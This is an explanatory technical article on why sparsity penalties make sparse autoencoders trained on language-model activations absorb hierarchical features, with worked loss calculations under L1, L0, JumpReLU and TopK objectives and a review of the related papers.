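# Why sparsity penalties make sparse autoencoders absorb hierarchical features

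## What a sparse autoencoder optimises and what absorption is

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each component stands for one concept a person can recognise. Feature absorption is a systematic fault in such dictionaries. A component that appears to track a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", does not activate on certain words that have the property, such as "short", because a more specific component also supplies the general concept for those words. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the training objective, which gives the faulty dictionary a lower loss than the correct one when one concept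 always implies another.

### Activations as sums of features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the activation vector. Single entries in that list, the neurons, often have no single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. A feature, in the sense used here, is a concept that the network represents as such a direction, and an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of them:

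x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token. Most strengths are zero. On the token "short", the sum might contain the direction for "starts with S", the direction for the word "short" itself, and a few others.

Networks seem to represent many more features than their activation vectors have entries, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions therefore cannot all be at right angles to each other. They overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

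Both ideas are hypotheses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the linear picture as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly. But absorption can occur even if both hypotheses hold. Chanin and colleagues assume that every feature is a direction and that few are active at a time, and the autoencoder still fails to recover the features once some of them form a hierarchy.

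### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues worked with vectors of 512 entries and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 hidden units. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with z for the hidden activations, the two steps are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

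x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each hidden unit is a latent. Its row of W_enc is its encoder vector, and its column of W_dec is its decoder vector. The first equation computes the latent's activation by taking the dot product of the encoder vector with x, adding a bias, and replacing a negative result with zero (the ReLU function). A latent "fires" when its activation is above zero. The second equation multiplies each latent's decoder vector by its activation, then sums the results and another bias to give the reconstruction x̂. The encoder vector therefore determines when a latent fires, and the decoder vector, which can be different, determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

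Many papers use "feature" for both the hidden units and the concepts. Chanin and colleagues call the unit a "latent" and the concept a "feature". The distinction is useful because absorption is a mismatch between latents and features.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this loss over a large sample of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations of all M latents, weighted by the sparsity coefficient λ. (Some implementations average the squared error over the entries of the vector and others sum it, so values of λ from different papers are not always comparable.) Neither term refers to the network's own features, so sparsity serves as a proxy for recovering them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham,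 Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experimental and theoretical work in which an L1 penalty does recover the features that generated the data. In absorption, the latents are sparse but do not correctly match the network's features.

Each decoder vector must also have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by rescaling the latents. Suppose a latent has activation 1 and writes the vector d. If training halves its encoder vector and bias and doubles its decoder vector, the activation drops to 0.5 and the latent still writes 0.5 × 2d = d. Its share of the penalty halves, but the same number of latents fire. Repeating this step would drive the penalty towards zero without making the activations any sparser. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe another way to prevent this, which is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before adding it to the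 penalty.

The L1 penalty is only one way to make the code sparse. A small example illustrates the main terms. If four latents have values of −0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 2.0 before the ReLU, the ReLU outputs 0, 0.3, 0 and 2.0.

- **L1** is the sum of the activations, here 2.3.
- **L0** is the number of latents that fire, here 2.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 only the 2.0 survives.
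- **BatchTopK** keeps k activations per input on average over a batch, so one input may use more than k latents and another fewer.
- **JumpReLU** sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training fits for each latent separately, and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, again only the 2.0 survives.

Researchers usually care about L0, but a small change in the weights almost never changes the number of active latents, so L0 provides no useful gradient. The L1 penalty does provide one, but it also pushes down the size of every activation, including those of latents that should fire strongly. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK and BatchTopK cap the number of active latents and need no penalty, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU autoencoders directly on an L0 penalty, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds. *BatchTopK Sparse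 Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed the cap so that complex inputs could use more latents than simple ones. According to Barez and colleagues, the plain L1 autoencoder now serves mainly as a baseline. It is still the natural place to start on absorption because the original argument uses it and the arithmetic is short.

### Parent and child features

Absorption concerns pairs of features in which one implies the other. Chanin and colleagues call f₁ the parent and f₂ the child if f₁ is present whenever f₂ is. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because the word "short" starts with S. Such pairs are common. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an October 2024 blog post, points out that any statement of the form "X is Y" gives one, such as "dogs are animals" or "3 is a number".

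Two features could in principle occur in four combinations. The implication rules out one of them.

| "Starts with S" (parent) | "Short" (child) | Probability | Example token |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | p₁₁ | short |
| present | absent | p₁₀ | snake |
| absent | present | 0 | none |
| absent | absent | p₀₀ | dog |

The parent is therefore present with probability p₁₁ + p₁₀, and the child with the smaller probability p₁₁. The hierarchy restricts which features occur together, but not their directions. In the basic argument, the parent and child directions are orthogonal.

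### The intended dictionary and the absorbed one

Suppose the autoencoder has one latent available for each of the two features. The intended dictionary assigns them in the obvious way.

| Latent | What it detects | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| 2 | "short" | "short" |

Latent 1 fires on the token "snake" and adds the parent's direction to the reconstruction. Both latents fire on "short", and their sum contains both directions. Neither fires on "dog". The reconstruction is exact in all three cases.

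The absorbed dictionary changes one entry in each column.

| Latent | What it detects | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "starts with S", except when the word is "short" | "starts with S" |
| 2 | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

"Snake" and "dog" are represented as before. On "short", latent 1 is now off, and latent 2, the absorbing latent, writes both directions by itself. The reconstruction is still exact, so the squared error is the same for both dictionaries. The sparsity term is lower for the absorbed dictionary, because it represents "short" with one active latent where the intended dictionary needs two.

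Latent 1 can make this exception if its encoder vector is the parent's direction minus the child's. When the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, the vector's dot product with "snake" is 1, and its dot product with "short" is 1 − 1 = 0. Under a strict implication, "short" never occurs without "starts with S", which is the row missing from the truth table. If it did, latent 2 would add the parent's direction on inputs where the parent was absent, and the reconstruction would be wrong.

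This case is full absorption, where the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present. In partial absorption, the parent's latent still fires when the child is present, but more weakly than it should. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a "hard" form and a continuous "soft" form, and finds that both damage the hierarchies in autoencoders for visual data.

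The usual way to inspect latent 1 is to read the tokens on which it fires most strongly. This won't reveal the problem, because all of those tokens start with S. The problem is that the latent fails to fire on some other tokens that start with S, and finding those requires an independent record of which tokens have the property. Such a record is easy to make for first letters, but there may be none for a concept like deception, which *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives as the worrying case. A monitor that relied on a deception latent would miss some instances without warning.

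### Absorption and feature splitting

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had described a year earlier. In splitting, a general latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found a clear instance in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Instead of a single "starts with L" latent, it had one for tokens that begin with a lower-case l and another for tokens that begin with a capital L. Each follows a rule that a person can state, and together they cover the original concept. For some purposes, the two latents are more useful than a single general one.

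If the same concept were absorbed, one latent would represent "starts with L" but skip "lion", and a "lion" latent would also write the "starts with L" direction. No sensible rule describes the first latent, because its exceptions depend on which words happen to have their own latents. The second mixes a fact about spelling with everything else the network represents about lions. Chanin and colleagues class absorption as a problematic form of splitting, but it can be distinguished from an ordinary split in practice. After an ordinary split, the general concept can still be recovered from a few latents that are plainly about it, whereas after absorption part of it is in latents that appear to be about something else.

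*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a different sense, for the collapse of a parent concept and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, into one shared direction. There the specific concepts lose their separate latents, whereas in the "short" example the specific latent survives and the general one develops a gap. The paper's formula for when the collapse is favourable therefore does not cover the kind of absorption in the "short" example.

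### Where the idea came from

Demian Till made the underlying argument in February 2024, before absorption had its name. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argued that the L1 penalty favours latents for common combinations of features over latents for the features themselves. Till's example has three features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature would have its own latent. The alternative has one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, which leaves none for feature 3. When features 1 and 2 occur together, one latent then fires instead of two. Till noted that this requires inhibitory encoder weights to stop the first two latents from firing when the pair's latent does.

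Till's alternative leaves nothing to represent feature 3, which increases reconstruction error. He acknowledged that it lowers the total loss only if feature 3 is rare enough and λ high enough for the gain in sparsity to outweigh the extra error. He also did not think a wider dictionary would solve the problem, because when the strengths of features 1 and 2 vary, training may use the additional latents for more mixtures of those two features.

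Till also used the argument to reinterpret feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found latents such as one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and conjectured that wider dictionaries were approaching a fine-grained set of true features. Till suggested that such a latent might be the sum of two features, "the" and "mathematical prose", which the penalty had combined. On his reading, the growing detail of wide dictionaries reflects the penalty more than the network. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post from March 2024, examined his question in models small enough for the true features to be known in advance.

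Chanin and colleagues released their paper in September 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. They contributed to the theory by singling out hierarchy, which removes the drawback in Till's example. Two features that can each occur alone produce three patterns (the first, the second, both), and firing one latent per pattern takes three latents. When the second feature implies the first, only two patterns remain, the parent alone and the parent with the child. Two latents cover them, the same number as the intended dictionary uses, so the absorbed dictionary is sparser without giving up any other feature.

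## Computing the saving under an L1 penalty

Fewer latents fire in the absorbed dictionary, but the L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations, not their number, so the saving has to be calculated. Chanin and colleagues do this in an appendix for a case simple enough to work out by hand. Their conclusion is right, but they overestimate the saving because one of their decoder vectors has a length greater than 1.

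### A path from the intended dictionary to the absorbed one

The calculation uses a parent feature f₁ and a child feature f₂, whose directions are orthogonal and have length 1. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, so "snake" is f₁ and "short" is f₁ + f₂. Every other feature has its own latent, which reconstructs it perfectly and does not respond to f₁ or f₂. The two remaining latents have no biases.

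Chanin and colleagues define a continuous path between the intended and absorbed dictionaries. A number δ, running from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), determines the weights.

| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

The term −δf₂ is the inhibitory weight that Till said such a solution would need. It lowers latent 1's activation when the child feature is present. The term δf₁ in the other row makes up for the drop in latent 1's contribution to the reconstruction.

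To check the reconstruction, only two facts about the features are necessary: f₁·f₁ = f₂·f₂ = 1, and f₁·f₂ = 0. When the parent occurs alone, x = f₁, and

z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂)·f₁) = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1

z₂ = ReLU(f₂·f₁) = 0

x̂ = 1·f₁ + 0·(f₂ + δf₁) = f₁

When both features occur, x = f₁ + f₂, and

z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂)) = ReLU(1 − δ) = 1 − δ

z₂ = ReLU(f₂·(f₁ + f₂)) = 1

x̂ = (1 − δ)f₁ + 1·(f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

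When neither feature occurs, both activations are zero and so is the reconstruction. The fourth combination, the child without the parent, never occurs because the child implies the parent. The squared error is therefore zero for every δ, and the dictionaries along the path differ only in their sparsity penalty.

On joint inputs the activations add up to (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ. On inputs with the parent alone they add up to 1. Weighting each case by its probability gives

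expected L1 cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The derivative of the expected L1 penalty with respect to δ is −p₁₁, so more absorption always lowers the penalty, provided that the child sometimes occurs. The sparsity coefficient λ scales this reduction but cannot change its sign, and there is no reconstruction error to offset it.

In the toy experiment that accompanies the proof, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Since the child never occurs without the parent, p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The expected L1 penalty falls from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25 with full absorption. This saving of 0.05 comes entirely from the 5% of inputs that contain both features.

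### Correcting for the length of the decoder vector

The second decoder vector, f₂ + δf₁, has length √(1 + δ²). At full absorption this length is √2, or about 1.41, whereas a unit-norm decoder requires a length of 1.

Rescaling alone can lower the penalty, which is why the unit-norm rule exists. Doubling the intended dictionary's decoder vectors and halving its activations would cut its expected penalty to 0.15, below the absorbed dictionary's 0.25. Part of the reduction in the published proof also comes from rescaling, since latent 2 adds a longer vector for the same activation.

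The correction is to divide latent 2's decoder vector by √(1 + δ²) and multiply its encoder vector by the same number. The latent then writes exactly what it wrote before, but its activation on joint inputs rises from 1 to √(1 + δ²). Latent 1 needs no change, because its decoder vector already has length 1. The cost on joint inputs becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The derivative of this expression is −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²). The fraction is always below 1, so the derivative is negative and the penalty still falls along the whole path, from 2 to √2. With the toy model's probabilities, the two versions compare as follows.

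| δ | Joint-input cost, published weights | Joint-input cost, unit-norm decoder | Expected cost, published weights | Expected cost, unit-norm decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 1.750 | 1.781 | 0.288 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.618 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 | 1.250 | 1.500 | 0.263 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.414 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

Full absorption saves about 0.029 per input, 59% of the published 0.05. The correction hardly matters when δ is small, because the decoder vector's length then grows only with δ², while latent 1's activation falls in proportion to δ. The penalty on a joint input therefore starts to fall at the same rate in both versions, 1 per unit of δ, but the corrected rate drops to 0.29 by the end of the path. The incentive to absorb is strongest before any absorption has happened, so a competing pressure could more easily stop the process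 near the end than at the beginning.

Weighting each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, instead of fixing that length at one, gives the same numbers. Applied to the published weights without rescaling, the weighted penalty on joint inputs is (1 − δ) × 1 + 1 × √(1 + δ²), as above. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that the two training problems always have the same optimal solutions, apart from a rescaling of the latents. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team judged the switch to the weighted penalty the most important change to its training method. Dorrell concludes that the improvement must have come from easier optimisation, since the best possible dictionary did not change. Switching between the two penalties therefore does not protect against absorption.

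Results from a trained autoencoder agree with the corrected figure. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the absorbing latent has an activation of 1.42 on a joint input, which is close to √2, whereas the published weights would give 1.

### Why a single aligned latent is cheapest

The value √2 is the length of the joint input f₁ + f₂. This is an instance of a general rule about L1 penalties. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs x exactly with activations zᵢ, none of them negative, and decoder vectors dᵢ of length 1. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so

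‖x‖ = ‖z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …‖ ≤ z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … = z₁ + z₂ + …

The right-hand side is the L1 penalty, so the penalty for exact reconstruction is at least the length of the input, ‖x‖. The two sides are equal only when every active latent's decoder vector points in the direction of x, and one such latent, with activation ‖x‖, is enough. Similarly, the path between opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1 is 2 units long along the sides and about 1.41 along the diagonal.

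When the parent occurs alone, the lower bound is 1, and both dictionaries reach it with a latent that points along f₁. When the parent and child occur together, the bound is √2. The intended dictionary has an L1 penalty of 2 on these inputs, because it activates two latents at 1 each, along the two sides of the square. The absorbed dictionary reaches the bound with a single latent along the diagonal.

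The absorbed dictionary reaches the bound on every input, so its expected L1 penalty of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271 is the lowest possible for exact reconstruction, whatever the weights or number of latents. This result is stronger than the published proof, which compares only the dictionaries along a single path.

A decoder bias does not help either. With a bias b, the latents only have to reconstruct x − b, so the bound for each input becomes ‖x − b‖. In this two-feature example, 75% of the inputs are zero vectors, so a bias of length t raises the bound by t on those inputs and lowers it by at most t on the other 25%. The average bound therefore rises by at least 0.75t − 0.25t = 0.5t, so the best bias is zero.

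A reader commenting on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* makes the same comparison for two features of strength A. Separate latents need a total activation proportional to 2A, while a latent for the combination needs √2·A. The commenter adds that something like this reasoning is also why people expect an L1 penalty to find true features. Both can be true because, by the bound, the latent with the lowest L1 penalty points along the feature when an input contains only one, and along the sum when it contains two.

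The penalty therefore favours combinations even when features are not hierarchical. Dorrell shows that, when latents are unlimited, a dictionary with one aligned latent for every input is optimal. Inputs can share a latent without increasing the penalty only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder bias, meaning in the same direction from it but at different distances. In one of Dorrell's experiments, the data form a cross in two dimensions, and a dictionary with 30 latents uses only four of them, one for each arm. A parent and child of fixed strength produce two rays, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so two latents are enough to reach the bound.

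The argument also holds when the two features have unequal strengths. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b on joint inputs, the L1 penalty is a + b with separate latents and √(a² + b²) with an aligned latent. With a = 1 and b = 5, the penalties are 6 and 5.10, so absorption reduces the penalty by 0.90, nearly all of the 1 that a separate parent latent would add. The absorbing latent's decoder vector points mostly along the child, and its cosine with the parent's direction is 1/√26, or about 0.20. A latent can therefore fully absorb the parent even when its decoder vector only weakly resembles the parent's direction.

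Exact reconstruction is a simplification, because under an L1 penalty, accepting a little error allows smaller activations and lowers the total loss. For one latent aligned with x, the loss is (‖x‖ − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = ‖x‖ − λ/2. (Dorrell derives the same shrinkage but writes the penalty as 2λ, so activations shrink by λ.) The remaining loss is λ‖x‖ − λ²/4. On a joint input with λ = 0.1, the absorbed dictionary therefore has a loss of 0.139. The intended dictionary shrinks two activations from 1 to 0.95 and has a loss of 2λ − λ²/2 = 0.195. The absorbed dictionary has the lower loss for every λ up to 2, at which point the intended latents would stop firing.

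### When the parent and child directions overlap

Orthogonality makes the arithmetic short, but features in superposition overlap. Let c be the cosine of the angle between f₁ and f₂. The joint input then has length √(2 + 2c). If the intended dictionary still has one latent for each feature, it still costs 2, and full absorption saves

2 − √(2 + 2c)

| Cosine c | Length of f₁ + f₂ | Saving per joint input |
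|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.342 | 0.658 |
| 0 | 1.414 | 0.586 |
| 0.1 | 1.483 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 1.732 | 0.268 |
| 0.9 | 1.949 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0 |

The saving shrinks as the directions come closer together, because the length of their sum approaches the sum of their lengths. It disappears only when the directions are identical. The slight overlaps that come with superposition make little difference. In one version of the experiment in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, ten features share nine dimensions and have cosines of about ±0.1 with one another. By this formula, absorption would save between 0.52 and 0.66 per joint input.

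The path from no absorption to full absorption also survives. The encoder vectors need an adjustment so that each latent ignores the overlap with the other feature, which is possible unless the two directions are parallel. With unit-norm decoder vectors, the cost on joint inputs is then

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ² + 2cδ)

and its derivative is negative for every c below 1. At δ = 0 the derivative is −(1 − c), so overlap weakens the initial incentive in direct proportion.

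Dorrell reaches a similar result without choosing a path, by deriving conditions that any dictionary must meet if no small change can improve it. For a pair of latents, the condition concerns how active one is while the other is off. Dividing latent 2's activation by its average and subtracting 1 gives a value that equals −1 whenever latent 2 is off. The dictionary can be optimal only if the negative of the cosine between the two decoder vectors lies within the range this value spans across all inputs where latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the two latents swapped.

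In the intended dictionary, latent 2 never fires while latent 1 is off, because every "short" also starts with S. The range is therefore the single value −1, so the cosine would have to be exactly 1, and any pair of distinct directions fails the test. In the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 is off on joint inputs, where latent 2 fires. With the toy model's 5% firing rate, the range runs from −1 to 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. The two decoder vectors, f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, have a cosine of 0.71, and −0.71 lies inside the range, so they pass the test. They also pass with the latents exchanged, where the range runs from −1 to 4. According to Dorrell, absorption has turned a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which this kind of training can represent stably.

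Dorrell's analysis covers any strict hierarchy, including one with varying strengths. Its condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so it can rule out the intended dictionary without showing which dictionary will replace it. The analysis also leaves out the encoder and allows the best activations for each input, which a single linear layer followed by a ReLU cannot always compute. This does not affect the two-feature example, because the encoder vectors above produce the required activations.

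### The remaining assumptions

The published proof assumes orthogonal features, no biases and fixed feature strengths. The first two assumptions are conveniences, but the third matters more. A single latent can represent inputs containing both parent and child only if the ratio of their strengths is constant, so that these inputs lie on one ray. Suppose the child has strength 1 and the parent only 0.9. At full absorption, latent 1 is off and latent 2 outputs f₁ + f₂, which contains too much of the parent and leaves a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Such errors can stop absorption partway.

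The proof also depends on strict implication, since a child that occurred without its parent would leave a squared error of δ² with the published weights. Evidence from trained autoencoders suggests that this assumption may often fail. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines latents that carry a first letter's direction in place of the parent latent, and reports that none of them is a child of that latent. In one example, the parent latent responds to an "s" near the start of a token and the absorbing latent to "st" anywhere in it. These concepts overlap on tokens such as "stasis", but neither implies the other. However, the paper compares latents, and the proof concerns the features behind them. After full absorption, the parent's and child's latents never fire together, even when one feature strictly implies the other. The "st" example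 is therefore better evidence against strict implication than the general finding that none of the absorbing latents is a child.

Chanin and colleagues acknowledge the last restriction, claiming that training will favour larger δ provided that the autoencoder "learns or is constrained to these forms" of encoder and decoder. The unit-norm calculation removes part of this restriction. At the start of the path, a small increase in δ lowers the loss, so the intended dictionary is not a local minimum, whatever other changes to the weights are available. At the end of the path, the triangle inequality rules out any exact dictionary with a lower L1 penalty. Neither fact guarantees that gradient descent from random weights will reach the absorbed dictionary, which has to be tested experimentally.

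## Computing the saving when active latents are counted or capped

Under an L1 penalty, every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active latents instead. In the two-feature example, the absorbed dictionary still has the lower loss under an L0 penalty, but only the last step towards it lowers the loss.

### A step instead of a slope

On "snake", only latent 1 fires, so L0 is 1 for every δ. On "short", latent 2 fires and latent 1 has activation 1 − δ. As long as δ is below 1, this activation is above zero and latent 1 counts in full, however weakly it fires. The expected count is therefore

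2p₁₁ + p₁₀ = 2 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.30 for every δ below 1

p₁₁ + p₁₀ = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 at δ = 1

These are the endpoints of the published L1 calculation, but here they need no correction for the decoder vector's length, because rescaling does not change the number of active latents. No other dictionary without biases can reconstruct the inputs exactly with fewer active latents on average, because each nonzero input needs at least one and 25% of the inputs are nonzero.

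Absorption saves one active latent per joint input, which lowers the loss on that input by λ. Unlike the L1 saving, this saving does not shrink as the two features' directions get closer.

The L0 and L1 penalties differ most at the start of the path. In the intended dictionary, each latent has activation 1 whenever it fires. A small change to the weights leaves those activations well above zero, so it cannot lower the number of active latents, and the reconstruction error is already zero. If features have fixed strength, the intended dictionary is therefore a local minimum under an exact L0 penalty but not under L1. This helps only if training, which starts from random weights, comes close to the intended dictionary.

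### What a JumpReLU threshold changes

With an ordinary ReLU, latent 1 stops firing on "short" only when its activation reaches zero. A JumpReLU latent stops as soon as the activation falls to its threshold. Suppose latent 1's threshold lies between 1 − δ and 1. The latent still outputs 1 on "snake", but on "short" it now outputs nothing, and the reconstruction lacks (1 − δ)f₁. Switching the latent off saves λ and adds a squared error of (1 − δ)², so it lowers the loss whenever

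(1 − δ)² < λ

With λ = 0.1, this holds once δ exceeds 0.68. Latent 2 is then the only remaining source of the parent's direction on "short", so minimizing the reconstruction error raises its share from δ to 1. A threshold can thus switch off a weak latent and skip roughly the last third of the path from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

The JumpReLU threshold also makes absorption harder to notice in the encoder. Without biases, a plain ReLU latent needs the full inhibitory term, f₁ − f₂, to output zero on "short". A JumpReLU latent with the encoder vector f₁ − 0.2f₂ has a pre-activation of 1 on "snake" and 0.8 on "short", so with a threshold of 0.9 it activates only on "snake".

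An exact count is constant over the first two thirds of the path, but training has to use an approximation. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trains its JumpReLU autoencoders with a method from Anthropic that replaces the count with a smooth function. Each latent contributes tanh(c·z·‖d‖), where z is its activation, ‖d‖ is the length of its decoder vector and c is a constant, set to 4 in the paper's language-model experiments. The contribution is close to 1 for a strongly active latent and falls to 0 as the activation does. On the path from the two-feature example, this function gives the following penalties for a joint input.

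| δ | Exact L0 | Smooth L0 (c = 4) | L1, unit-norm decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.999 | 2.000 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.995 | 1.781 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.964 | 1.618 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.762 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.414 |

The smooth version has a small slope at the start, about 0.005 per unit of δ, compared with 1 for L1. Near the end its slope is 4, compared with 0.29 for L1. The smooth count therefore pushes hardest toward absorption when absorption is nearly complete, the reverse of L1. A dictionary that has drifted halfway should end up fully absorbed, while one close to the intended solution is barely pushed toward absorption.

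In practice, the flat region does not prevent absorption. The Gemma Scope autoencoders, in which Chanin and colleagues first documented it, use JumpReLU.

### How a cap rewards absorption

TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity term in the loss, so absorption can lower the loss only by reducing reconstruction error. In the two-feature example with k = 1, the intended dictionary would use two latents on "short" but can keep only one, and the missing feature adds a squared error of 1. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs the input exactly with one latent. With k = 2, both dictionaries are exact and have the same loss.

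The two dictionaries differ again when other features are active. If "short" appears together with an unrelated third feature and k is still 2, the intended dictionary needs three latents and has to drop one. The absorbed dictionary needs only one latent for "short" and can use the other for the third feature, so absorption lowers the error on a feature outside the hierarchy.

The selection step can even replace the inhibitory encoder weight. Suppose latent 1 reads and writes f₁, latent 2 reads and writes (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and no weights are negative. On "snake" their activations are 1 and 0.71, so with k = 1 the selection step keeps only latent 1. On "short" they are 1 and 1.41, so it keeps latent 2, the absorbing latent, and zeroes latent 1, the parent's latent, which would otherwise have fired.

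A cap that is too tight also creates a slope where an L0 penalty has none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for TopK autoencoders with orthogonal features, no biases and tied weights, meaning that each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are the same. If some inputs contain more active features than the cap allows, the dictionary with one latent per feature is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Their argument tilts one latent slightly towards a feature that the cap has excluded. In the "short" example with k = 1, suppose that latent 2 survives and that its vector becomes (f₂ + εf₁)/√(1 + ε²). The squared error on that input is then

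(1 − ε)² / (1 + ε²)

It starts at 1, initially falls at a rate of 2 per unit of ε, and reaches zero at full absorption (ε = 1). On "snake", latent 1 still has the larger activation, so the tilt does not increase the loss there.

The numerical example in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest proof happens to be a strict hierarchy. The parent feature f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with the child feature f₂ on another 40%, and f₂ never occurs alone. With one active latent allowed, separate latents for f₁ and f₂ have an expected error of 0.4. They compare this with a dictionary whose first latent mixes f₁ and f₂ in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, which has an error of 0.154. The absorbed dictionary, with one latent along f₁ and another along f₁ + f₂, has an error of zero.

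### The BatchTopK experiment

Chanin and colleagues tested a capped autoencoder on synthetic data. They found their four-feature toy model too small for this, because a k that is large relative to the dictionary prevents the autoencoder from learning correct features at all. They therefore used 12 orthogonal features, all of strength 1. The parent is present on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. Ten independent features are each present on 15%. A BatchTopK autoencoder with k = 2 showed a clear absorption pattern between the parent's and child's latents, in both the encoder and the decoder. (The caption of the figure gives k as 12, which would let every latent fire on every input and remove any pressure to economise. The value in the text is the plausible one.)

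The authors explain that absorption makes the code sparser, which permits better reconstruction at a given k. Simple arithmetic supports them. The average number of features present is

0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.15 = 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14

Full absorption removes one active latent whenever the child is present, which is on 24% of inputs, so the average number of active latents falls from 2.14 to 1.90. The intended dictionary exceeds the cap of 2 by an average of 0.14 latents per input. Each dropped latent leaves out a feature of strength 1, so the expected squared error is 0.14. The absorbed dictionary fits under the cap and has no error.

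On the same data, the error depends heavily on the kind of cap. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents per input, whereas plain TopK limits the number for each input, so an input with five features exceeds a cap of 3 even if the average input has only two. Counting the latents that each dictionary would have to drop gives these expected errors.

| Cap | Intended dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
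|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| TopK, k = 3 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The incentive disappears for BatchTopK once k reaches 2.14. With TopK, it shrinks as k grows but persists even when k is well above the true average number of features per input, because there are always some inputs with more features than usual.

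### When the cap leaves enough room

When k is above the true average, the BatchTopK loss is the same for the two dictionaries, so whether absorption occurs depends on the starting weights and the course of training. The 12-feature experiment used a single value of k, below the true average, so it did not test this case.

*Sparse but Wrong* comes closest to a direct test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders on five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. With k = 2, the autoencoder recovered all five features. With k = 1.8 (a batch average can be fractional), the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. Training had started from the correct dictionary, so the loss must have driven the change. When the correlation was negative, the component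 was negative too.

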